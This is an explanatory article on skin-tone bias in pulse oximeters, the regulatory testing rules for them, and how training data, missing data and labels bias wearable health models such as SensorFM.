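If the pulse changes red light by 0.8% and infrared light by 1.0%, the ratio of red to infrared change, R, is 0.8. A common textbook approximation is saturation = 110 − 25 × R, which gives 90%. The reading depends on the size of the pulse as well as its timing. If shaking adds 5 percentage points of variation to both colours, R becomes 5.8 ÷ 6.0, or about 0.97, and the reading falls to 86%. Strong movement pushes every reading towards 85%, the reading when R is 1. This can cause a false alarm in a healthy person and hide a dangerous drop in someone whose true saturation is 75%.

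The division removes the effect of melanin exactly only for light of a single wavelength. If darker skin halves both the steady red light and the red pulse at that wavelength, their ratio stays the same. But an ordinary light-emitting diode produces a range of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs more of the shorter red ones, so the light that reaches the blood is slightly redder than the designers intended. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less of this redder light, so R drops and the oximeter reads high.

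*Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias* (2026) uses this explanation to predict how often oximeters miss low oxygen. The calculated risk was 2.1 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, consistent with published findings. Single-wavelength light sources would reduce the risk by 83% for Black patients and by 65% for white patients, whose skin also contains melanin. These are model predictions, and a trial with real devices could give different results.

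### How the calibration curve carries the bias

Companies cannot calculate the relationship between R and saturation accurately enough from physics alone, so each fits a curve to measurements from volunteers. Healthy adults breathe air with progressively less oxygen while staff draw blood samples from an artery. A laboratory instrument called a CO-oximeter measures the true saturation of each sample, usually between 70% and 100%, and the company pairs it with the value of R when the sample was drawn. The finished oximeter uses this curve to convert every user's R into a saturation reading.

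That curve describes the average volunteer. Suppose melanin lowers R by 0.08 in people with dark skin, which adds 2 percentage points to their reading. If one volunteer in ten has dark skin, the fitted curve will read 0.2 points low for people with light skin and 1.8 points high for people with dark skin. If half the volunteers have dark skin, it will read 1 point low for people with light skin and 1 point high for people with dark skin. Recruiting more people with dark skin spreads the error more evenly between the groups but leaves the 2-point gap. To close it, the company has to change the light source or give the software information about the user's skin.

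One experimental device, ChromaSense, calibrates itself to each person. In early testing on 50 people, its readings came within 1.4% of a standard reference oximeter at normal oxygen levels, according to HospiMedica's *Adaptive Pulse Oximeter Improves Oxygen Measurement Across Skin Tones*. That result doesn't show how accurate the device is when oxygen is low, which is when bias matters most. If the reference was an ordinary optical oximeter, it may have had the same error that ChromaSense is meant to correct.

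### What hospitals have found since 2020

Researchers had reported the problem for decades, but it became widely known during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2020, a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from hospital patients. The researchers looked for occult hypoxaemia, which they defined as a true saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%. According to HospiMedica, they found it in up to 17% of the Black patients, roughly three times the rate among white patients.

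The study relied on hospital records, which listed race but not skin tone. Later researchers measured skin tone directly. Hendrickson and colleagues presented one such study, EquiOx, in March 2025. Among its 631 hospital patients, oximeters read low on average but too high in 20% of observations (American College of Cardiology, 2025). Readings that were too high were more common in patients with dark skin. *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance* (MIMS) reports an adjusted mean error of −2.4 points for white patients and −1.5 for Black patients, and a root mean square error of 3.9%.

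A gap of 0.9 points in mean error can double the rate of the errors that matter most, falsely reassuring readings. Suppose patients have a true saturation of 87%, and errors in both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. To display a reassuring 92% or higher, the oximeter has to read at least 5 points high. This happens in about 1.2% of readings when the mean error is −2.4 points, and in about 2.4% when it is −1.5.

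The home oximeters that England's National Health Service gave to Covid patients have a similar problem. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026) tested five of these fingertip models on 903 critically ill adults in 24 intensive care units. The devices were less accurate for people with darker skin, according to BMJ Group's *Home fingertip oxygen monitors less accurate for people with darker skin tones* (2026). Intensive care patients often have poor circulation, so the errors may be smaller in people who are well enough to be at home.

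The bias can also affect diagnoses that rely on changes in oxygen. Sleep clinics often count an interruption in breathing only if saturation falls by at least 4 points. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) describes an analysis by Azarbarzin and colleagues of two large US studies. The share of interruptions meeting this rule was 21% lower in Black participants than in white participants in one study and 20% lower in the other. They found no comparable difference when they scored the interruptions by the heart's response.

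An oximeter would cause this only if its error grew as oxygen fell. A device that is correct at 96% but shows 93% when the true value is 92% records a drop of 3 points instead of 4, so the interruption does not count. If the device read 2 points high all night, the same drop would still measure 4 points. Laboratory studies have found that the errors of some oximeters differ more by skin tone at low saturations, which fits this explanation. But the researchers compared people by race and had no blood samples, so real differences in how far oxygen fell could account for part of the result.

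Some devices show almost no bias. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pooled more than 10,000 data points from nine studies of one oximeter, and the only significant gap between dark and light skin was 0.28 points. Medical Economics (2025) reports a root mean square error of 1.47% in a hospital study of another company's device, Masimo SET, but that result covers only the first 50 of a planned 502 patients. Each result applies to a particular oximeter and doesn't show that other companies have solved the problem.

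### How to measure skin tone

Race is a poor substitute for skin tone because people of the same race vary widely in pigmentation. In EquiOx, hospital records listed 21% of patients as Black, but only 14% of all patients were darkly pigmented when measured with instruments, so at least a third of the Black patients were not darkly pigmented by that measure. Hendrickson recommends collecting both kinds of data because race affects health in other ways and "is not the same thing as skin pigmentation" (quoted in ConsultantLive's *Skin pigmentation may impact capability of pulse oximeters*).

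Researchers use three main scales for skin tone.

| Scale | What it records | Steps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | How easily skin burns and tans in the sun | 6 types | Testers often guess the type from appearance |
| Monk Skin Tone | The closest match on a chart of shades | 10 shades | The match depends on the tester, the lighting and the print |
| Individual typology angle (ITA) | Lightness and yellowness, measured with an instrument | Continuous, in degrees | It requires equipment and varies across the body |

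The Fitzpatrick scale was designed to judge how skin responds to sunlight, so it is the least suitable scale for grouping people by skin pigmentation. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* tested the devices on 34 healthy people and found that testers using the scale often classified people as darkly pigmented when the individual typology angle (ITA) did not. Such mistakes put people with lighter skin in the dark group, which can hide a real gap in oximeter performance. Even so, nine of the 11 oximeters performed worse in the darkest group than in the lightest.

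ITA comes from two numbers on a standard colour scale, L* for lightness and b* for yellowness:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*)

Skin with an L* of 70 and a b* of 20 has an ITA of 45°. Much darker skin, with an L* of 30 and a b* of 12, has an ITA of about −59°. Testers should measure ITA where the sensor sits, because it can differ considerably between the back of a finger, the wrist and the forehead of the same person.

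The working group behind the international oximeter standard spent about two years comparing methods of describing skin tone. In *Towards achieving even distributions of participant skin tones*, it chose the individual typology angle (ITA) for its precision and added the Monk scale because people find shades easier to relate to than an angle.

### Thirty-four oximeters under four sets of rules

The largest recent comparison, *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, shows how much a device's result depends on the rules used to judge it. Researchers tested 34 oximeters on healthy adults whose blood oxygen they lowered in the laboratory, and recorded skin tone with both the Monk scale and ITA. They tested each device on at least 24 people, at least a quarter of whom had dark skin. They then judged the devices by two existing sets of rules and two that they expected from the FDA and the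 International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

| Rules | What an oximeter must show | Passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, 2017 | Root mean square error of 4% or less | 28 |
| FDA, 2013 | Root mean square error of 3% or less | 22 |
| Anticipated ISO | Limits on error and on differential bias | 21 |
| Anticipated FDA | Stricter limits on error and on differential bias | 1 |

The FDA published its proposed criteria in January 2025, in the draft guidance FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). An oximeter should meet all three:

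- The root mean square error is below 3% across all participants.
- The mean error differs by less than 3.5 percentage points between any two of three Monk groups (shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10) when true saturation is 70% to 85%, and by less than 1.5 points when it is higher.
- The mean error changes by less than the same amounts over a 100-degree change in ITA at the sensor.

To pass, an oximeter needs its whole 95% confidence interval, not just the measured value, to fall within each limit, much as in an equivalence test. That is very hard with 24 people. Suppose people's average errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With eight people in each Monk group, the confidence interval for a gap between groups extends about 1.5 points either side, so an oximeter would pass the 1.5-point limit only if the measured gap were almost exactly zero. With 50 people in each group, the interval extends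 about 0.6 points, and a measured gap of up to 0.9 would pass. The pass rate of one in 34 therefore reflects the small cohorts as well as the oximeters, and more devices passed when the cohorts were larger.

Eleven of the 34 oximeters had a more positive mean error in people with dark skin than in those with light skin. The other 23 did not, although cohorts of this size could easily miss a modest gap. The finding still helps explain why studies of single devices disagree, and testers can't assume that two oximeters have the same bias.

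The researchers also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly selected random groups of participants and checked whether the oximeter would pass with each group. This is how they found the 18 devices whose verdict depended on the volunteers. An oximeter with a true error close to 3% might have a measured error of 2.8% in one group and 3.2% in another. A company that tested several groups and submitted only the best result could get a mediocre device approved. In its draft, the FDA tries to prevent this by asking companies to recruit participants consecutively and to account for everyone who enrolled, including those with missing data.

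### The FDA's draft and the objections to it

Under the current guidance, from 2013, companies should test an oximeter on at least ten healthy adults, of whom at least two, or 15% if that is more, have dark skin. But researchers at Johns Hopkins searched the FDA's public summaries of cleared oximeters and found that only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour, according to Sleep Review.

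Under the draft, companies would test at least 150 healthy adults and collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings and blood samples. Each Monk group would make up at least a quarter of the participants, and at least half of the darkest group would have an ITA of −50° or lower. No participant's data could have been used to fit the calibration curve. Companies could then state on the label that the oximeter performs comparably across skin tones, and the FDA would publish a list of such devices. For oximeters already on sale that need no major changes, the agency plans to review the new data within 30 days, according to Undark (2025).

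The FDA has not finished the guidance. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the document only as "under construction". On 1 October 2026, the agency moved the final version to its second tier of priorities for the coming year, meaning it will publish the guidance if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will be a recommendation that companies can decline to follow.

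ISO moved faster, replacing its 2017 standard in April 2026 with *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), which lowers the permitted error, requires more participants with a wider range of skin tones, and makes companies calculate differential bias.

The main objection to the FDA's draft concerns its figure of 150 participants. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association called the number arbitrary and noted that ISO had recommended 24, according to RAPS. Lipnick, Ehie and colleagues, who study oximeters, made a more detailed case in a *JAMA* article, reproduced in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. They agree that ten people were too few, but warn that only one or two manufacturers may be able to run such large studies soon, which could raise prices and reduce access to oximeters. The right number depends on how consistent each device is, so they prefer a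 study that can stop early when the results are clear. The FDA's draft allows this but does not set a minimum. Their proposal is better than a fixed number, as long as the confidence intervals must still meet the limits.

Lipnick and colleagues also object that the draft still lets companies warm participants' hands. Warmth increases blood flow and strengthens the pulse, so an oximeter performs better in the laboratory than on a patient with cold fingers, and the gap between skin tones may disappear. The FDA would only ask companies to report how strong the pulse was. The draft also sets an ITA limit for only half of the darkest group, so a study could meet every requirement with just 12.5% of its participants having objectively dark skin.

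The draft excludes oximeters sold for general wellness, sport or aviation, which is its most important limit for consumer products. A watch that displays blood oxygen as a wellness feature can therefore reach the public without any of these tests. But the FDA notes that such a feature may supply data to software the agency does review, such as a sleep apnoea notification, and says the guidance may then help in evaluating the oxygen reading.

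### Heart rate from a watch

The evidence of skin-tone bias is weaker for heart-rate readings than for oxygen readings. Shcherbina and colleagues (2017) tested seven wrist devices on 60 volunteers who sat, walked, ran and cycled. Errors were larger for people with darker skin, and also for men and people with a higher body mass index. Bent and colleagues (2020) tested six devices on 53 people across the Fitzpatrick scale and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between skin tones. Errors were about 30% larger during activity than at rest, and accuracy differed significantly between devices.

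Neither study settles the question. Fifty-three people make only about nine for each Fitzpatrick type, too few to rule out a moderate gap, and manufacturers have since changed their sensors and software. The optics suggest that skin tone should matter little for someone sitting still in a warm room, and more when movement, cold or a loose strap has already weakened the signal. *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap* makes a similar point about oximeters and calls for research on dark skin combined with poor circulation and low-quality devices. A company should therefore test people with dark skin while they exercise and while their hands are cold, because a test at rest could miss a gap that appears only in those conditions.

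### Body mass, age and irregular rhythm

Skin tone has received most of the attention, but other differences between bodies can matter as much. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to report participants' age, sex and body mass index but sets no limit on how much the error may differ between those groups. A device could pass every skin-tone test and still perform badly on people with obesity, who may have more fat between the sensor and the blood vessels and on whom the watch may fit less closely.

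Circulation in the hands often weakens with age, which makes each beat harder to detect. Arteries also stiffen, so the pulse wave travels faster and changes shape. Stiffening has little effect on a beat count, but software that estimates blood pressure from the shape of the wave may confuse the effects of stiffer arteries with those of higher pressure if it was trained mainly on data from younger people.

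An irregular rhythm can make a watch miss weak beats even when the optical signal is excellent, as in the earlier example of atrial fibrillation. An early beat is weak because the heart has had less time to fill. Suppose a heart beats at intervals of 1,000, 600, 1,400 and 1,000 milliseconds, where the beat that ends the 600-millisecond interval is early. The average interval is 1,000 milliseconds, or 60 beats a minute. If the watch misses the early beat, it records intervals of 1,000, 2,000 and 1,000 milliseconds and reports 45 beats a minute. Software that discards unusual intervals as noise might remove the long one and report 60, which is correct here, but it would also remove the evidence that the rhythm was irregular.

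## How training data and labels make a model biased

A model can give some people worse advice than others even if its sensor works equally well on every body, because it learns from whatever people and labels its developers could get. Bias can come from who is in the data, whose records have gaps, how the outcome was labelled, and which patterns the model uses to predict it. Google's SensorFM is a useful example because Narayanswamy and colleagues describe its data in enough detail for an outsider to check all four.

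### How SensorFM learns from unlabelled records

SensorFM takes in one day of a person's data as a grid, with a row for each of 34 measures (such as heart rate, steps and minutes of deep sleep) and a column for each of the day's 1,440 minutes. During training, software cuts each row into 20-minute pieces, hides many of them and has the model estimate the hidden values from the rest. Sometimes it hides random pieces, sometimes every measure for a stretch of time, as if the user had taken the watch off, and sometimes whole rows, as if a sensor had failed. The training score is the average squared difference between the estimates and the real values.

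To do well, the model has to learn patterns, such as heart rate rising with steps and falling during sleep. The researchers then keep the part of the model that summarises a day as an embedding and stop training it. For each of the 35 outcomes, they use data from people with labels to fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the embedding, then test it on people they had held back.

The model gets no health labels in the first stage, but that stage can still favour some people over others. Because the score is an average over all records, a pattern found in 2% of people contributes only about 2% of it, so reconstructing that pattern badly has little effect on the score. Data cleaning can also remove data from unusual people. The researchers cap heart rate variability at 125 milliseconds to limit the effect of extreme values, many of which are sensor errors. But the cap may also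 erase some of the evidence of atrial fibrillation, as can software that discards irregular heartbeats as noise.

### Who owns a device and agrees to share its data

The five million people were Fitbit and Pixel Watch users who had agreed to share their data. The researchers selected them partly by device, because older models have fewer sensors. The three studies that supplied the labels were more selective. All three used data from people who already owned a Fitbit, and two also required an Android phone. The metabolic study accepted only people who had worn their device on at least 75% of days over three months or more. The mental health study excluded anyone whose health severely restricted their movement.

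Each of these rules has a practical reason, but their effects multiply. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population, and 20% of its members own a tracker. If 40% of those owners agree to share their data, and half of those who agree wear the device often enough, 4% of the group ends up in the dataset. If the figures for everyone else are 40%, 50% and 80%, 16% of them are included. The group's share of the dataset is then about 6%, less than a third of its share of the population.

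The usual test is to compare the dataset with census figures, but counting children in the census total can hide how underrepresented older adults are. In the comparison Narayanswamy and colleagues publish, people aged 60 to 79 make up 13.7% of the labelled participants and 17.9% of the US population. That population figure includes children; among adults, the share is about 23%. People aged 80 and over make up about 5% of adults, but only 19 of the 13,985 labelled participants.

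The comparison also appears to swap two census figures, giving 18.7% for Black residents and 12.1% for Hispanic residents, when the 2020 figures are the other way round. Of the labelled participants, 4.0% are Black and 5.5% are Hispanic, so by the correct census figures each group has about a third of its national share or less.

Coarse data can hide a selection problem. *Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors Associated with Fitbit Ownership* covers 633,547 members of All of Us, a large US government health research programme, of whom 8.3% had a Fitbit on record. Typical household income was $65,999 in the areas where members with a Fitbit lived and $64,848 where the other members lived, a difference of less than 2%. But these figures are averages for large postal regions that include both rich and poor people. The Fitbit group also appears to include people who had received a free device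 from the programme.

Participants' own answers show a much larger difference. *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* (Patten, Preble and colleagues, 2026) compares members who shared data from their own Fitbit with members who received one from the programme. Household income was below $25,000 for 9% of the owners and 23% of the recipients. Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs was also about twice as common among the recipients.

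Comparing the training data with a census shows who is missing, but not whether their absence harms the model. A skewed sample can still produce a model that works for everyone if a signal means the same thing in every group. If its meaning differs between groups, as with the oximeter calibration curves, the model will fit the largest group best. A developer can check whether leaving out a group harms the model by training one model with that group's data and one without it, then testing both on members of the group whose data neither model has seen.

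A stronger test uses two separately recruited samples. The American Life in Realtime study gave devices to a sample chosen to represent US adults, including people who would not have bought one. Its researchers trained one model to detect Covid-19 infection on this sample and another on All of Us members who had brought their own devices. In results published in 2025, the model trained on the representative sample stayed about as accurate when tested on the device owners, while the model trained on the owners lost much of its accuracy on the representative sample. If the only problem had been that the two studies recorded infections differently, both models should have lost accuracy on the other sample. The comparison covers only one outcome, but it is direct evidence that a smaller, better-chosen sample can produce a model that works for more people.

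### Why more data does not remove the bias

A large dataset can still be biased, although companies often cite size as evidence of fairness. In the All of Us data, the median number of daily steps was 6,867 among the 32,035 people who brought their own Fitbit and 5,797 among the 22,474 who received one, so even a large sample of one group would misrepresent the other.

Suppose a company wants to know the typical step count of people like those in the second group, but recruits only owners. The spread of the owners' step counts implies a standard deviation (SD) of about 3,270 steps. The 95% confidence interval for a median extends about 1.96 × 1.25 × SD ÷ √n on either side of the sample median, where n is the number of people recruited.

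| Owners recruited | 95% confidence interval for median daily steps | Includes 5,797? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,734 to 8,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 6,614 to 7,120 | No |
| 32,035 | 6,822 to 6,912 | No |
| 1,000,000 | 6,859 to 6,875 | No |

With 50 owners, the interval is at least wide enough to include the right answer. With a million owners, it is only 16 steps wide and more than 1,000 steps too high. The extra people reduce random error, but every one of them comes from the same skewed source. (Neither group is a random sample of Americans, and some owners' records go back many years, so part of the difference may reflect when people wore the devices.)

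SensorFM's results also suggest limits to what more training data can do. Narayanswamy and colleagues gave the largest version of the model an average score on the yes-or-no tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Increasing the number of people in the first stage of training from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the average score from 0.634 to 0.692, but going from 500,000 to five million raised it only from 0.746 to 0.752. These scores are averages over everyone tested, so they don't show whether any group that started with worse predictions caught up.

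A larger dataset contains more people from small groups, which helps if their data include the information the model needs. SensorFM's unlabelled data include 104,315 people aged 80 or over, probably enough to learn their daily patterns. But only 19 people of that age have labelled data, so the researchers have almost no way to learn or test how those patterns relate to health.

### Whose data are missing, and why

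Not everyone who joins a study provides usable data. In *Characterization of Post-Viral Infection Behaviors Among Patients With Long COVID*, researchers enrolled 172 patients but included only those with at least 20 hours of Fitbit data a day on at least seven days. Only 82, fewer than half, met that rule. They were on average more than four years younger than the others, and 37% were Hispanic, compared with 55% of the others. People gave forgetfulness, rashes and difficulty with the technology as reasons for not wearing the device. A study can therefore analyse a much narrower group than it recruited.

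SensorFM's metabolic study lost even more of its participants. It enrolled 4,416 people, but only 1,655 had complete personal details, laboratory results and at least 14 days of wearable data. An alert might catch 80% of cases among people like those 1,655, but only 60% among people like the rest. If the condition is equally common in both groups, the alert would catch about 68% of cases overall, but the study would report 80%.

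Gaps in watch data do more or less harm depending on why they occur. If batteries fail at random, the estimates are less precise but not biased. If older people wear their watches less often, the developer can correct for it as long as the dataset records age. The hardest case is a gap caused by the value the watch would have measured. Suppose someone's resting heart rate is 60 on 20 healthy days and 72 on 10 days of illness, an average of 64. If they wear the watch on 19 of the healthy days but only 3 of the sick days, the recorded average is 61.6, and nothing in the remaining data shows that this is too low.

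To test for this, a developer can compare people who have complete data with those who don't, using facts recorded for everyone at the start, such as age, language and illness. It can also contact a random sample of those who stopped wearing the device, and recalculate its results under several assumptions about the missing days. *Population differences in wearable device wear time*, which draws on data from 11,901 All of Us members, warns that differences in how long people wear a device can hide real signals. SensorFM can estimate missing stretches of a day, but it bases those estimates on patterns in the data people did record.

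Quality filters create another kind of gap. *HiMAE* (Lee, Tanade and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for Samsung on about 80,000 hours of green-light pulse signals from 47,644 people, keeping only segments that passed a quality check. Filtering out noise is sensible, but signal quality also depends on the person's body. In the earlier example, the pulse was ten times as large as the noise on lighter skin and four times as large on darker skin. A filter that required a ratio of five would keep the lighter-skinned person's data and discard all of the darker-skinned person's. The developer should report how much data the filter rejects in each group and test the model on some of the rejected segments, because users will produce similar ones after release.

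### What the labels really record

A model can learn only the outcome its labels record, which may differ from the one its developers care about. Of the 35 outcomes in the SensorFM tests, Narayanswamy and colleagues list 21 as self-reported, eight as scores from standard questionnaires and six as laboratory results. High cholesterol, one of the six listed as laboratory results, may also be self-reported, because its definition and sample size match those of the survey's diagnosis questions.

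Self-reports are common because a phone survey can reach thousands of people cheaply, while a blood test needs an appointment and a laboratory. People usually know their age, but they can report a disease only if a doctor has diagnosed it.

Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups have high blood pressure. Doctors have diagnosed 80% of the cases in group A but only 50% in group B, whose members see a doctor less often. A survey that counts only diagnosed cases would label 24% of group A and 15% of group B as having the condition. A model that learned these labels well would give people in group B lower risk scores than people in group A with the same true risk. It would also look well calibrated in both groups, because the test data has the same faulty labels as the training data.

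To find the problem, the developer has to check some labels in each group against a reference method, in this case by taking cuff readings from people selected at random, regardless of their survey answers. About 40 people with high blood pressure in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 80% versus 50%. Since 30% of people have the condition, the developer would have to measure about 130 people in each group. This costs far less than testing everyone, but detecting smaller gaps would require many more people.

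A label can also be too broad. The survey had a single answer option for respiratory conditions, with asthma, sleep apnoea and chronic lung disease as examples. These conditions affect the body in different ways, so a model trained on this label may detect whichever is most common among the participants and miss the others.

Questionnaire scores have other weaknesses as labels. The PHQ-8, the depression questionnaire in the SensorFM tests, asks about tiredness and trouble sleeping as well as low mood. A watch that detects poor sleep can therefore predict part of the score without detecting depression, and may give a misleading result for someone who sleeps badly because of a new baby or a night job. The researchers also turn the score into a yes-or-no label at 10 points, so people who score 9 and 10 get different labels even though their answers are almost the same. They acknowledge that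 such cut-offs add noise and recommend testing against clinically verified outcomes.

### What shortcuts the model can learn

A model trained to predict a label will use any pattern that helps, including ones that have little to do with the condition. Such a shortcut works in the training data but can fail for people in whom the pattern and the condition don't occur together.

Age is a common example. Suppose a study has 100 older people, of whom 40 have high blood pressure, and 100 younger people, of whom 10 do. A model that uses only age group gives every older person the same high score and every younger person the same low one. Researchers often evaluate such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, counting ties as half. This model's AUC is 0.70, which many readers would find respectable.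 Within each age group, it is 0.5, no better than guessing.

A developer should always compare a sensor model with one that uses only demographic facts. SensorFM's overall count is 24 wins in 30 tasks, but the detailed results from Narayanswamy and colleagues list 31 tasks. The demographic model did better on seven of them: three heart-risk scores, diabetes medication, high cholesterol, prediabetes and treatment for a sleep disorder.

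The size of SensorFM's advantage also varied widely. In predicting whether someone took medication for depression or anxiety, its AUC was 0.819, compared with 0.594 for the demographic model. For insulin resistance, the figures were 0.761 and 0.717. For a diagnosis of cardiovascular disease, they were 0.712 and 0.701, a difference well within the variation between test runs. A product that offered the cardiovascular prediction would add very little to what a user's age, sex, weight and race already suggest.

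Even a clear advantage shows only that the sensor data contain extra information about the label, which may not be information about the disease. SensorFM received no information about who the users were, yet a simple formula applied to its embedding estimated their age to within about four years on average. The embedding also identified people in work with an AUC of 0.912, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for those with low incomes, with an AUC of 0.814. The demographic model used age, sex, body mass index and race, but not work or income. SensorFM could therefore have outperformed it on some tasks partly because the sensor data reflected working hours or poverty, both of which affect health. A fairer comparison would add work and income to the demographic model.

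The same results show that a model can still use race or income when they are left out of its inputs. Adding demographic facts to SensorFM improved its performance on 22 tasks, but usually only slightly, and the improvement shrank as the model grew. The researchers suggest that large models learn such traits from the sensor data.

A model can also learn to detect treatment instead of the disease. People with diagnosed high blood pressure often take medication, and one common type, beta blockers, slows the heart. A model trained on diagnoses might learn to associate a slow heart rate in an inactive older person with high blood pressure. It would then detect people who are already being treated and miss the untreated ones, for whom an alert would be most useful. Testers can check for this by taking cuff readings from people without a diagnosis and measuring the model's performance on them alone.

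Missing data can reveal which device someone bought, and perhaps how much they could spend, because some trackers lack sensors that others have. To check whether this affects a model, a developer can train a simpler one only on the pattern of missing data. If the simpler model predicts the outcome better than chance, the full model may be using that pattern too. Companies also calculate steps, sleep stages and heart measures differently. Narayanswamy and colleagues trained and tested SensorFM only on Fitbit and Pixel devices, and say that it would probably need further adaptation to work on other brands.

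### Auditing a dataset

An audit starts with documentation. Developers should record where the data came from, who was eligible, which devices people wore, how many participants were lost at each step, which cleaning rules they applied and the exact wording behind every label. Recording this information takes only staff time, but reconstructing it later is hard. Most of the problems described above are visible in SensorFM because its researchers published these details.

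Next, the audit should compare the data with the people the product will serve, who may differ from the census population. SensorFM's unlabelled data come from more than 100 countries, so US figures are a poor standard for them. If a product is for people over 65, the audit should compare its data with that age group.

The most informative step is to report results for each group. Narayanswamy and colleagues break their results down by task, model size and amount of data, but not by age, sex or race, and they say that future work will need validation in specific subgroups. Their labelled data would often include too few people to report results by group. About 35 people in the data reported a cardiovascular diagnosis, and if 4% of them were Black, that would be one or two people.

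An audit by group is impossible if the dataset doesn't record the groups. Google did not collect race for the five million people in SensorFM's first stage of training. The researchers write that these data lean towards white users, but they can't measure by how much. Lee and colleagues write that HiMAE's participants capture "broad demographic" variability, but this doesn't replace a count of the people in each group. For pulse signals, the count should include skin tone.

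One remedy is to ask a random sample of the dataset's participants for the missing details, although those who answer may differ from those who don't. Another is to leave the training data as they are and recruit a separate test group with full records, which costs more but tests the finished model directly.

Guessing people's demographics from their signals is cheaper than collecting them, but it invades users' privacy, and wrong guesses hide part of any gap in error between groups. For example, if two groups of equal size have a true gap in mean error of 8 mmHg and the guesses misclassify 20% of each group, the measured gap is 4.8 mmHg.

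### Recruiting new people or reweighting the old ones

The most reliable way to fix a skewed sample is to recruit the people it lacks. When All of Us began giving out Fitbits, 9.7% of recipients were Black and 10.9% were Hispanic, compared with 5.5% and 4.4% of those who brought their own. The share aged 75 or over rose from about 3% to 10%. At $99 each, Fitbit Airs for 25,000 people would cost about $2.5 million, not including staff, support or laboratory tests.

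Giving people a free device doesn't remove every bias from the data. More than a quarter of the people who received one had an advanced degree, far above the national share, because everyone in All of Us had first volunteered for a research programme. *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights* also found that fewer of them had at least a year of data than of the people who used their own device. A recruitment budget therefore has to include help with using the device and follow-up with people who stop wearing it.

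Reweighting is much cheaper because it uses data the developer already has. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If a group makes up 20% of the population but 10% of the sample, each member counts twice.

Weighting corrects little of the gap in the All of Us data, where device owners' typical step count is 1,070 higher than that of people given a device. Weighting the owners to match the recipients' ages lowers their typical count by about 180 steps, a sixth of the gap. Weighting them by race and ethnicity instead changes it by about 15 steps. Both results are approximate because they average the medians published for each group. Owners and recipients differ mainly in something else, perhaps their health or interest in exercise, and weighting can correct only for recorded differences.

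Large weights also make a sample less informative. For the sample to match the ages of US adults, each of SensorFM's 19 labelled participants aged 80 or over would have to count as about 38 people. The 13,827 participants whose age is known would then be only as informative as about 4,700 unweighted ones, according to a standard estimate that divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Most of the loss comes from those 19 people, whose individual quirks would strongly affect the model. A developer could limit their weights, but the model would still reflect mostly younger people. It would be better to recruit several hundred more people over 80, or to release the product without claiming that it works for that age group.

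## For whom and under what conditions an estimate holds

The application range of an estimate is the set of people, conditions, devices and purposes for which evidence supports it. A company knows roughly how large the errors are within this range, but not outside it. SensorFM, for example, had only 19 labelled participants aged 80 or over, so its predictions could be accurate or badly wrong at that age.

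An estimate's application range, meaning the people and conditions for which it holds, is different from its bias and random error. Suppose researchers test a blood pressure band on seated adults aged 20 to 60 and find a mean error of 1 mmHg and a standard deviation (SD) of 6 mmHg. Both figures describe only seated adults of those ages. The band might do just as well on a 75-year-old who has just climbed a flight of stairs, but the test gives no reason to expect that. Testing ten times as many seated adults aged 20 to 60 would make both figures more precise but would not widen the application range.

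### The four limits of a range

Apple's hypertension notification is a good example because its limits are unusually well documented. According to Apple (2025), the watch records the pulse signal for 60 seconds about every two hours, and a model scores each recording for signs of high blood pressure. Software averages the scores over 30 days and alerts the user if the average is above a threshold, but the watch never displays a blood pressure reading. The clearance summary from FDA (2025) gives the official limits on use.

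| Limit | Inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| People | Adults aged 22 or over with no diagnosis of hypertension | Pregnant users, people with a diagnosis |
| Conditions | Recordings made while the wearer is awake and sitting still, over 30 days | Sleep, movement, too few recordings |
| Device and software | Watch Series 9 or later and Ultra 2 or later, with a fixed algorithm | Older watches, the cheaper SE, untested updates |
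| Purpose | Prompting someone to check their blood pressure with a cuff | Diagnosis, tracking blood pressure, checking whether treatment works |

A user can meet the limits on person, conditions and device and still be outside the range because of their purpose. For example, a 50-year-old with no diagnosis might wear an eligible watch every day, get no alert for a month and conclude that a new diet has lowered their blood pressure.

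### When users differ from the study population

After release, the people who use a system may differ from those in the study, the condition may be more or less common among them, or the same signal may mean something different. Reweighting can correct for some of these changes.

Statisticians call a change in who uses the system covariate shift. Apple's notification detected 29.6% of participants with stage 1 hypertension, the milder form, and 53.7% of those with stage 2. The study had similar numbers of each, so its overall sensitivity was 41.2%. If 70% of users with hypertension have stage 1, the expected sensitivity is 0.7 × 29.6 + 0.3 × 53.7, or about 37%. This calculation works only if the study included every group of users and the system performs the same way within each group as it did in the study.

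A change in how common the condition is, or prevalence shift, is also fairly easy to correct, as long as the signals of people with the condition look the same as before, and so do the signals of people without it. The odds of a condition are p ÷ (1 − p), where p is its probability, and the correction is:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the condition among users ÷ odds in the study)

Suppose a model gives someone a 40% risk of hypertension, based on a study in which 31.4% of people had it. If only 14% of the product's users have hypertension, that person's odds fall from 0.67 to 0.24, a risk of about 19%.

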